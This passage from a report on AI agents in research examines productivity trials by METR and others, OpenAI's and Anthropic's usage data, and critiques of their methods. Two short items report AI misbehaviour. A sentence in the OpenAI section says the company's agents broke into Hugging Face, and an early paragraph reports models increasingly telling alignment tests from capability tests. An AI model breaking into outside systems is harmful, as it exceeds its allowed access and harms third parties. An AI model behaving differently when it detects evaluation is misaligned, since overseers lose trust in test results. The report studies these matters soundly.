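He also worried that heads of labs often lack the time to follow detailed arguments, which gives their students little reason to check them. He thought this would be less of a problem with agents because checking would take little effort. But checking was the part that Arcadia Impact's researchers struggled with, which suggests otherwise, at least for now. Cunningham expected junior researchers to struggle to contribute, and Papailiopoulos no longer needs students for the quick tests he used to give them.

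METR has also used agents in real research on evaluations. According to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. They reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because a test environment looks fake. Exploring the tests for telltale signs is a good task to delegate, because a person can check whether each sign an agent reports is really there.

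### How far to trust these accounts

People who are excited about agents have more reason to write about them, and people rarely post about a project that failed within an afternoon. Arcadia Impact is unusual in describing a failed run in detail. The two sceptics wrote more about what they expected from agents than about what happened when they used them. One hadn't installed a coding agent, and the other was mostly judging tools that nobody had built yet.

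The hours are estimates, and nobody did the same project without AI for comparison. The researcher in February might never have run the experiment by hand, so the time saved could overstate the value gained. These projects also relied almost entirely on Claude, so they may not show how other companies' agents behave.

Independent checking is even rarer. Kahle's theorem is an exception, because a computer checks the proof. In the February experiment, the same person reported the success and looked for the errors. That researcher was frank about what went wrong, but the researcher on the concept task would presumably have written an honest account that was mistaken.

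Full logs would let other people look for problems that the first researcher missed. Arcadia Impact has asked other groups to share their logs and plans to measure whether runs succeed more often when people spend longer defining the task and the score.

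## Randomized trials of AI-assisted work

Those accounts rely on people's own estimates of the time they saved, whereas a randomized trial can measure it. METR ran such a trial with experienced software developers in early 2025. AI made them slower, although they expected it to make them faster and still believed afterward that it had.

### METR's trial in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

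Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer listed a real bug or feature from their own project, if possible one that would take no more than two hours.
2. They forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip allowed or forbade AI. If it allowed AI, the developer could use any tool, or none.
4. They did the task, usually while recording their screen, and submitted the code, which another contributor typically reviewed.
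5. They reported how much time they had spent before and after the review.

Developers described their tasks before each one was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so they couldn't appear more productive with AI just by taking on extra work or splitting one job into several. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

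| | Effect of AI on time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less | 76 |
| The developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 80 |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, or from 102 to 139 minutes.

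The developers seem to have known how long they worked. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% when calculated from the times they reported and 25% when calculated from the length of the recordings. They were wrong about how long the work would have taken without AI. A developer who spent 119 minutes on a task and thought AI had saved 20% must have believed it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, when it would have taken 100. Surveys that ask people to compare their work with a month without AI, including METR's own 2026 survey, depend on the same kind of guess.

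By chance, the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI, on average, and the others 106. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, where T is the time a task took, F is the forecast without AI, and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed it and 0 if not:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

A β of about 0.174 gives the 19%, because e^0.174 ≈ 1.19. Simply dividing one average by the other would have given 34%.

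The lower end of the interval is close to zero, and a method that also accounted for the choice of developers gave a somewhat wider interval. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against the 20% gain developers believed they had than for a slowdown.

The trial also covers only one setting. A later reanalysis estimated what other trials might find if AI's effect varied between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics. In that case, 95% of results would fall between 55% less time and 193% more time with AI, and the chance that AI slows people down on average would be between 66% and 79%. The range is this wide largely because of that assumption, since a single trial can't show how much results vary between trials. Still, the range is a reason to be cautious about applying the 19% figure to other kinds of work.

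### Why AI slowed these developers down

Developers could choose when to use AI, so someone who always knew when it would help should have been at least as fast with AI allowed as without it. The slowdown suggests that developers often gave AI work they would have done faster themselves.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and knowledge that nobody had written down. The trial was too small to test each cause properly, so the researchers call this part of their analysis speculative.

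AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they already knew well. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) estimated that AI saved three hours. Another thought no AI agent could outperform the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of a project. The subject a person knows best may therefore be a poor place to start delegating work to AI, even though they can check the results best there.

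Unwritten context made this worse. One developer knew that a strange-looking line had to stay because it handled an old data format, but the model had never seen the data. Explaining such details takes time, and people may not realize that the model needs the explanation until it makes a mistake. Anthropic's engineers described the same difficulty in explaining their code to Claude.

Checking and correcting the AI's work also took time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and another 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things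 up, but this didn't make up for the added time.

The projects' high standards help explain why so much AI code needed changes. In preliminary tests, agents working alone often got the main part of a task right but left out documentation, tests or the required formatting, which developers on these projects have to add. A researcher who wants a rough plot can accept such code as it is, but still has to check that the plot is correct, and few research groups have reviewers as strict as these projects do.

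The developers were better at ranking tasks by how much AI would help than at predicting its overall effect. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less they expected it to help, the more it slowed them down. So people's reports of which tasks AI helps with more may be more reliable than their estimates of how much faster it makes them.

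Experience with the tools might also have mattered, but the trial couldn't show this. The only developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, another developer, whom AI had slowed down, reported having had over 100 hours of experience before the trial. Including that developer brought the estimated gain for experienced users to roughly zero.

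### What delegation felt like to one participant

One of the 16 participants is the only active maintainer of a program of just over a million lines of code that reproduces much of a web browser. Over about a month of weekends in early 2025, the maintainer did nine tasks with AI allowed and ten without.

One of the nine was to write many similar tests for known bugs. The agent ignored the project's conventions, even though the task seemed ideal for delegation because it was repetitive and the neighbouring files had plenty of examples. It left out links to the bug reports and invented new things to test instead of reproducing what users had reported. After the maintainer refined the prompt, the agent sometimes produced three or four tests in a row that needed no changes, but then it would go wrong in some bizarre way and the maintainer had to start a new session.

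The maintainer forecast that this task would take an hour, and it took 4 hours and 20 minutes. The overrun isn't evidence that AI slowed the work, because nobody knows how long the tests would have taken by hand, and the maintainer also misjudged tasks done without AI. One of those took 90 minutes instead of the forecast 60, and another took 6 minutes instead of 20.

The maintainer found that trying to get the agent to do everything was like a game, and more fun than typing out nearly identical tests, but didn't think it was faster. Other participants said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of developers continued to use Cursor after the trial. Some of them may have mistaken easier work for faster work. They may also have been happy to give up a little speed for comfort, in which case AI was worth more to them than the timings suggest.

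The maintainer could have written down the project's conventions for the agent, but expected this to take more time than it would save on nine tasks. It would be more worthwhile for someone who uses agents every day. The maintainer would rather have written detailed descriptions of all nine tasks, given them to separate agents at once, and reviewed each agent's code while the others worked. The trial was not designed to measure that way of working.

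### The follow-up and the tasks developers withheld

By August 2025, when METR began a second trial, many more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. The procedure was nearly the same as in the first trial, and the table again uses 100 minutes without AI as the baseline.

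| Developers | Effect of AI on time | 95% interval | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 82 (62 to 109) |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 96 (85 to 109) |

Both intervals include zero effect. The change from 119 minutes to 82 can't be attributed solely to better AI tools over the half year, because the later figure leaves out six of the original 16 developers. The new recruits' estimated gain was smaller, which is a little surprising because some of them worked on smaller and newer projects, where AI should help more if the first trial's explanation of the slowdown is right. The intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance.

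METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it, because it would be too painful if they were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

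To see which way this biases the estimate, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes each and the other four to 25.

- **If the developer submits all ten**, the average time with AI is (6 × 95 + 4 × 25) ÷ 10 = 67 minutes, a saving of 33%.
- **If the developer withholds the four that AI helps with most**, the average is 95 minutes, a saving of 5%.

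The coin flip is fair in both cases, and the second answer is correct for the six remaining tasks but wrong for the developer's whole job. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they were assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again hide some of the gain.

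Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Counting all the time until the agent finished would make AI look slow, but counting only the time spent on prompts and review could leave out the effort of switching between tasks. Some developers said the quality of their code or the number of tests they wrote depended on whether they could use AI, so the two groups of tasks didn't always produce equivalent work.

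METR concludes that the true gain is probably larger than its estimates. It thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much more.

Participants withheld the tasks where they expected AI to save the most time, because they might have been assigned to do them by hand. Their remarks suggest that they also wanted to avoid tedious work. They may have overestimated the time savings, as developers did in the first trial. But those developers could tell roughly which tasks AI would help with most, so the withheld tasks probably included many of the best ones to delegate.

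### How much the effect varied between tasks and developers

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the follow-up data METR published to estimate how much the time saved with AI varied. AI saved about 6% of the time across all tasks and developers. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the other tasks. The developer who gained the most saved an estimated 25%.

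TFD tried several thresholds and chose one hour partly because it made the difference between tasks larger. It also gives no margins of error. The difference between 5% and 12% is therefore only suggestive, but it fits the first trial, where developers could also pick out the tasks on which AI would do relatively well.

TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing data, assuming that half of all tasks and half of all developers had stayed out of the trial. With rounded figures, it works like this:

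1. The missing tasks gain 7 percentage points more than the observed ones, which is the difference between 12% and 5%. Averaging 6% and 13% gives 9.5%.
2. The missing developers all gain as much as the best developer in the data. Averaging 25% and 32%, to allow for their missing tasks as well, gives 28.5%.
3. Averaging the two groups gives 19%, close to TFD's own figure of 20%.

TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favor large gains and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. It assumes that half the tasks were missing, whereas METR reported only that 30% to 50% of developers had withheld at least some tasks. But the calculation also assumes that the missing tasks resemble the ones in the data. If many of them were like the 20-hour job that AI finishes in two, a saving of 90%, the true gain could be well above 20%. The data can't show whether they were, because developers didn't submit those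 tasks.

### Earlier company trials found gains

Before METR's trials, most experiments with AI coding tools had found that the tools made people more productive. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that 4,867 developers in three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company completed about 26% more tasks with AI, and that the least experienced gained the most. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites smaller gains at individual companies, with weekly pull requests increasing by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

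These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the field experiments tested first-generation tools, which suggested code or answered questions. People used these tools more to get help with their work than to delegate it.

They also measured a different outcome from METR, the number of completed tasks or pull requests. That number can rise because developers do more or because they divide the same work into smaller pieces. Even a real increase in individual output may not fully reach a company's customers, because code review can become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found this across 718 firms.

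Laboratory experiments avoid the counting problem by giving everyone the same task. In the best-known experiment, developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues object that participants could see the tests their code had to pass, and that the models' training data probably included many similar programs. The task was also well specified and involved no existing project to understand, which made it nearly the opposite of the work in METR's first trial.

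These findings don't necessarily conflict, because AI could speed up a newcomer on a small, standard task and slow down an expert on a familiar million-line project. The studies differ in so many ways that their average result would be hard to interpret. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of developers' productivity, ten of them randomized, and reports substantial differences in their design. Seven took place in laboratories, four in open-source projects and three in companies.

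### Learning a new skill while delegating

If AI helps most with unfamiliar work, people may come to delegate the work they are least able to check. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still learn from unfamiliar work when they use AI. They asked 52 mostly junior engineers to write two features using Trio, a Python library none of them knew (Anthropic, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills*, 2026). The engineers were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant, which could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked. All of them then took a quiz on the work.

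The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes, 30% of the time available, writing questions to the assistant. AI therefore doesn't always save much time on unfamiliar work, even when it can do the whole task.

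Engineers who had AI used it in different ways, which Anthropic identified from screen recordings.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | Below 40% | Fastest |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | Below 40% | Not reported |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | Below 40% | Slower |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 65% or more | Not particularly fast |
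| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 65% or more | Slowed by reading the explanations |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more | Second fastest |

The trial randomly assigned access to AI but not these ways of using it, so better programmers may have chosen to write the code themselves and might have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny. But the two people who had the AI write the code and then asked about it worked almost exactly like the four who delegated, apart from those questions. If the questions explain the higher scores, asking them is an easy way to keep the ability to check delegated work.

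The assistant in this trial was a chatbot, and Anthropic expects coding agents to have a stronger effect on skills. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested how well people understood code they had written with agents. Those who had used agents were better at extending their code by hand afterwards, but they had started from more correct code and did not understand it better. When the researchers adjusted for the code's initial correctness, the agent users did worse. People understood more when the agent had written simpler code, so a researcher may benefit from asking for a plain script instead of a more elaborate one.

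Neither experiment followed people for months, so the results can't show whether someone who delegates every day loses skills or eventually learns by reviewing the AI's work. They do support the worry among Anthropic's staff that delegating code makes people worse at supervising it.

### A pilot with newer models and a fixed task

Because so many people now refuse to work without AI, METR is considering other designs. It could pay more, run shorter and more intensive trials, or have each developer use AI for every task or for none. The last design would give participants less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. METR could also give everyone the same task, so that participants can't choose which tasks to withhold.

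METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design, published in November. Participants had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The pilot randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of active working time. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

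Both groups used AI, so the pilot didn't measure how much faster either was than people working without it. If Opus 4.6 already helped with this task, the total gain from Fable 5 would be more than 1.8 times. An advantage of comparing two models is that nobody has to give up AI. METR counted people's active hours, so time spent waiting for an agent didn't distort the result.

Making a known script faster is closer to AI research than fixing bugs in open-source software is. But METR chose the goal, and running time is an unusually clear measure of success, so the task is among the most well-specified a researcher does. The factor of 1.8 therefore applies to work that is easy to delegate, and a better model might help less with deciding what to train or why.

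### Research tasks that a trial cannot fix in advance

In the invented experiment on whether a model cheats less when it sees signs of a test, a trial like METR's could randomize whether the researcher may use AI to write the test program, write the judge's instructions or make the plots. These tasks all have a recognizable end. But the random assignment would come after she had chosen the question and worked out the design, which took 10 of her 40 hours. METR's software trials left out similar work. The tasks in the first trial didn't include design discussions or reviewing other people's code, and developers said the tasks were smaller than their usual ones.

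Unlike the developers' code, hers would also be short and mostly written from scratch, and nobody would reject it for poor formatting. Several likely causes of the early 2025 slowdown would be weaker or absent, so AI probably speeds up building an experiment like hers more than it sped up those developers, even with the same tools. Unwritten context could still cause trouble, because she may have a clear idea of what counts as cheating but not include all of it in the instructions.

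Completion time would also be a less useful measure in a trial of research work. In METR's first trial, a finished task was usually a good one, because another contributor usually reviewed the code and code that the projects accepted rarely contained mistakes. A finished experiment can still be wrong, as when the alignment researcher's agent completed one in a day with a data problem in 68% of the runs. That experiment would have counted as a fast success if nobody had looked for errors. A trial of research work would need people to check the results as well as time the tasks, and for open-ended tasks they might disagree about what a correct result is.

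Randomizing people instead of tasks, as in Anthropic's experiment with social scientists, lets participants choose their own questions. Someone with an agent might pick a project too laborious to do by hand, and the trial would capture the effect of that choice. But the two groups would be doing different work, so comparing their hours would mean little. Counting papers would show whether the group with agents finished more, but other researchers would have to judge whether it chose better questions, preferably without knowing who had used an agent.

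## Usage records at OpenAI and METR

Anyone running a trial has to choose the tasks or participants beforehand. Usage records cover whatever people gave to agents in their ordinary work, including tasks that nobody would put in a trial. In February 2026, METR analyzed transcripts from seven of its own staff. OpenAI published usage records for its whole research organization in September and updated them in November.

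### Agent-workdays and daily spending

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

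An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours. A researcher could reach that by running four agents for a little over six hours each. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against treating the figure as three extra researchers. An agent that spends eight hours retrying a failing job adds as much to the total as one that finishes a useful experiment in the same time.

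"Researcher" is also a broad term here, covering everyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median user may therefore rarely design experiments.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives a figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. The August figure is per day of human work. If people work five days a week, the October figure is about 8 per workday, roughly two and a half times the August level. The median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400 by October.

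Spending on agents shows that people find them worth running, but it doesn't show how much they gain. OpenAI tried to measure the gain by asking its research staff what their team would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the number of respondents at 101.

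If six people with these agents are worth as much as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.67 times as valuable. That is within the 1.4 to 2 range METR found in its survey of technical workers. But the question was hypothetical, and staff who lost the frontier agents might still have had weaker ones, so the gain over having no AI could be larger.

### The automated research intern

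OpenAI's main claim in September was that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that does "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The definition is also easy to satisfy. It covers only well-specified tasks, allows a person to steer the system, and sets no minimum success rate, so an agent that finished one in ten of the longer tasks could arguably qualify.

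OpenAI emphasizes success rates for tasks of up to eight hours, which provide little evidence about tasks that take a few days. The claim may still be true, but it implies less than the word "intern" suggests, since an employer would expect a human intern to finish most assignments. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up.

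### Why a share of tokens is not a share of decisions

OpenAI used Epoch AI's six phases of research, and the categories within them, to classify the text that agents produced for its researchers and find out what the researchers use agents for. In January, most of the text was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, and technical help and monitoring training runs had grown notably. High-level planning was still a minimal share.

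People probably kept the planning for themselves, but token counts are poor evidence of this because choosing a direction takes very few words. If the researcher who tests whether models cheat used an agent throughout her experiment, and even asked it which of three questions to study, that choice would account for very few of the tokens.

| What the agent writes | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on which question to study | 500 | 0.2% |
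| Prompts, test program and judge's instructions | 200,000 | 80% |
| Status checks while the trials run | 40,000 | 16% |
| Plots and a draft of the results | 9,500 | 3.8% |

Suppose an agent advises a researcher on which question to study, and planning is 0.2% of the agent's output. That share is the same whether she follows the advice or chooses a question herself, even though in the first case the agent has made the most important decision in the project. OpenAI counted only what the agents wrote, so its figures would also miss a choice she made over lunch with a colleague.

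Agents also make decisions while they write code. An agent writing 400 prompts decides many times what an ordinary customer's request looks like, and one of those decisions could create the difference in vagueness that spoils the result. All of this work, including the decisions, would count as building.

A task can also grow rapidly while remaining a small share of agent output. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, agent output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August. If planning had stayed the same small share of that output, the amount of planning text would also have risen 124-fold.

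For its November update, OpenAI used a more direct method, asking researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers who worked on pretraining (a model's initial training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started working well only after Codex suggested a change.

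Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. People may tend to remember an idea as their own, especially after a long conversation with an agent, so these answers could understate what Codex contributed. But they are better evidence about research judgment than token counts. They suggest that AI had begun to contribute ideas in pretraining, where a new method can often be tested against a clear score, before it did in safety work.

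OpenAI's researchers mostly thought they were still better than agents at choosing which ideas to pursue. One pretraining researcher agreed but had no confidence that this would last.

People at OpenAI have spent more time on alignment research as the use of agents has grown. Between January and September, documented workweeks on safety and alignment increased by 77%, because the company hired people and existing researchers moved from other work. The increase was fastest after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

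### How OpenAI measured success

For its September report, OpenAI randomly sampled 2% of conversations from January to July. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. A model judge then looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded.

Success rates generally rose over those months for several task lengths. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention, so the success rate for that group was more than double the rate at which agents succeeded on their own. An intervention might be a one-line reminder or an hour of rewriting, so the number of interventions doesn't show how much work people had to do.

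In the November update, the success rate for agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated. If researchers learned not to delegate the tasks agents fail at, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

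The judge's method also affects these numbers, because OpenAI's September charts leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the chart would show a success rate of 57%, though the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common for open-ended tasks, so the rates mostly describe work with a recognizable result. The chart of success over time also leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which would remove the rarest kinds of delegation first.

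TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that work that seems complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If nobody finds such a mistake before the conversation ends, the record gives a model judge little evidence that the task failed.

### Which research tasks agents finished alone

Success depended heavily on the type of task.

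| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Some of this matches Owen's 2024 ratings, which put monitoring training runs among the easier tasks to automate and left it unclear how hard organizing large runs would be to automate.

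Between August and October 2026, agents succeeded at 58% of analysis tasks, compared with 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure and 69% of communication tasks. The result for analysis is surprising because Owen had put it among the hardest tasks. The analysis tasks may have been shorter. The judge may also have missed more of the failures in analysis, because a plausible but mistaken reading of a graph is harder to notice than a program crash.

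The 29% for environments matters most to alignment researchers, who often build artificial situations to see how a model behaves. OpenAI's environments for training its main models are probably much more complicated than 200 invented office tasks, and agents may do better on small environments. Even so, researchers should expect to do a lot of correcting when they use agents to build environments for experiments.

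### Fewer questions for human experts

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours, where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them to spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. OpenAI doesn't know of another channel run by people where those questions might have gone.

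This evidence doesn't depend on a model judge or on anyone's estimate of time saved. Someone who is stuck and can ask colleagues for help has little reason to keep asking an agent that gives useless answers. Better documentation or more private messages between colleagues could also explain some of the decline. But agents were giving much more technical help by August and answered technical questions well, so they are probably the main cause.

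Agents can also be good at work that depends on private knowledge, such as the cluster problems one of Owen's interviewees described. OpenAI's staff now say that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's own infrastructure. If an agent can read the internal code and error messages, the same problem doesn't need to have been in its training data.

### Naam's 15-minute horizon

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), was less impressed by OpenAI's September data. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that this success rate fell to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes, and says the results for July were similar to the average for the whole period. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours.

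Naam's 15 minutes is consistent with the 86%, but the data are weaker evidence that this length stayed the same. OpenAI's chart of success with and without intervention combines all the months from January to July, so it can't show a trend. July could also resemble the average simply because much of the sample came from the summer. OpenAI sampled conversations at random, so months with more use made up more of the sample, and agent use rose steeply during the year.

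If the number of conversations doubled every month while the success rate rose by five percentage points a month, from 50% in January to 80% in July, July would supply about half the sample and the average success rate would be about 75%. July's rate would be only about five points above the average, even though agents had improved by 30 points since January.

The 80% threshold also hides improvement on longer tasks, because agents can get much better at those without becoming reliable at short ones. In March, agents completed fewer than a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. By October they completed nearly half, so the task length at which they succeeded half the time was probably around two hours.

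In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used the updated data to estimate an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in agents' tools. He found that the horizon at OpenAI had grown from June to October, but much more slowly than predicted by benchmark-based forecasts, which put it 33 times higher.

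Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, the 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. Naam mentions this difference but thinks the gap is too large for it to explain. Researchers may also have given agents vaguer and harder work as the models improved, which would keep success rates low for tasks of the same length.

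His argument is stronger as a warning about full delegation. If a project consists of ten short tasks, and an agent has an independent 86% chance of succeeding at each, it has a 22% chance of completing all ten without help. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes would do better. If it doesn't, a person who checks the work after each task can stop a failure from ruining the tasks that follow, which may be why people intervened so often in the longer tasks.

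### METR's 5,305 transcripts

OpenAI's success rates don't show how much time agents save. In February 2026, METR tried to estimate this from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. It calculated a time savings factor for each person and day:

1. Divide the day into ten-minute windows and add up those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts once even if the person was using several agents.
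2. Have GPT-4o summarize what the agents did, keeping the changes to the code.
3. Have GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the successful results. Failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents count as zero.
4. Divide the engineer's estimated time by the person's time.

For example, someone who typed messages in 24 ten-minute windows spent four hours with Claude Code. If GPT-5 estimated that the results would have taken an engineer 20 hours, the factor is 20 divided by 4, or 5.

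The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for variation between days.

| Staff member | Average number of main agents at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Person A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans so that agents could work alone for one to three hours or more. Multiplying A's factor by A's hours gives about 130 hours of engineering a day, or more than a year and a half of full-time work over A's 26 active days. This total shows why the factor shouldn't be taken literally. METR considers it a soft upper bound on how much more productive each person became.

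A's most extreme transcript had a factor of 196. In it, an agent evaluated 23 tools for organizing knowledge after two messages, work that GPT-5 estimated would have taken a person about 13 hours. Someone doing this by hand might have tried three or four of the tools and picked one. For another sample, a staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them, which made up about 47% of the estimated time, wouldn't have existed without AI.

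The factor also leaves out work done without Claude Code. If the person who saved 16 hours with Claude Code spent another four hours that day in meetings, the day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI instead of eight, an overall speed uplift of 3. If 47% of the Claude Code work was worthless extras, only 10.6 of the 20 hours it would have taken without AI count, and the uplift falls to about 1.8. The extras are probably worth something, so the gain in value would lie between 1.8 and 3.

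GPT-5's estimates were probably too high as well. They were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 estimates by METR staff, but usually higher. GPT-5 tended to count a session as successful if the user left without complaining. It also rated each transcript separately, so it could count work that a later session had undone. When several staff members estimated their own gains for a few days, every estimate was lower than the calculated gain.

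Counting only the ten-minute windows with typed messages can underestimate or overestimate the time people spend. Half an hour spent reading an agent's results without typing counts as no time, while a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes. Undercounting matters more for research, where people may spend a long time deciding whether to trust a result.

People who ran more agents at once had higher factors, but data from seven people are not enough to establish that running more agents caused this, or that the extra output was valuable. METR encouraged AI companies to run similar analyses on their own transcripts. OpenAI's September report gives the agents' running time and success rates, but not how long people spent directing the agents and checking their work, which is needed to calculate the time saved.

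## Anthropic's records of what Claude does and leads

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has published data on how often agents finish the tasks people give them. It has also published records of how much code Claude writes and how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation. In September 2026, Anthropic added an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads.

### How much of the code comes from Claude

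In May 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of the code it merged. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders have publicly given a current figure of 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code that never go into production. Researchers write a lot of such code, so the higher figure may be closer to their experience.

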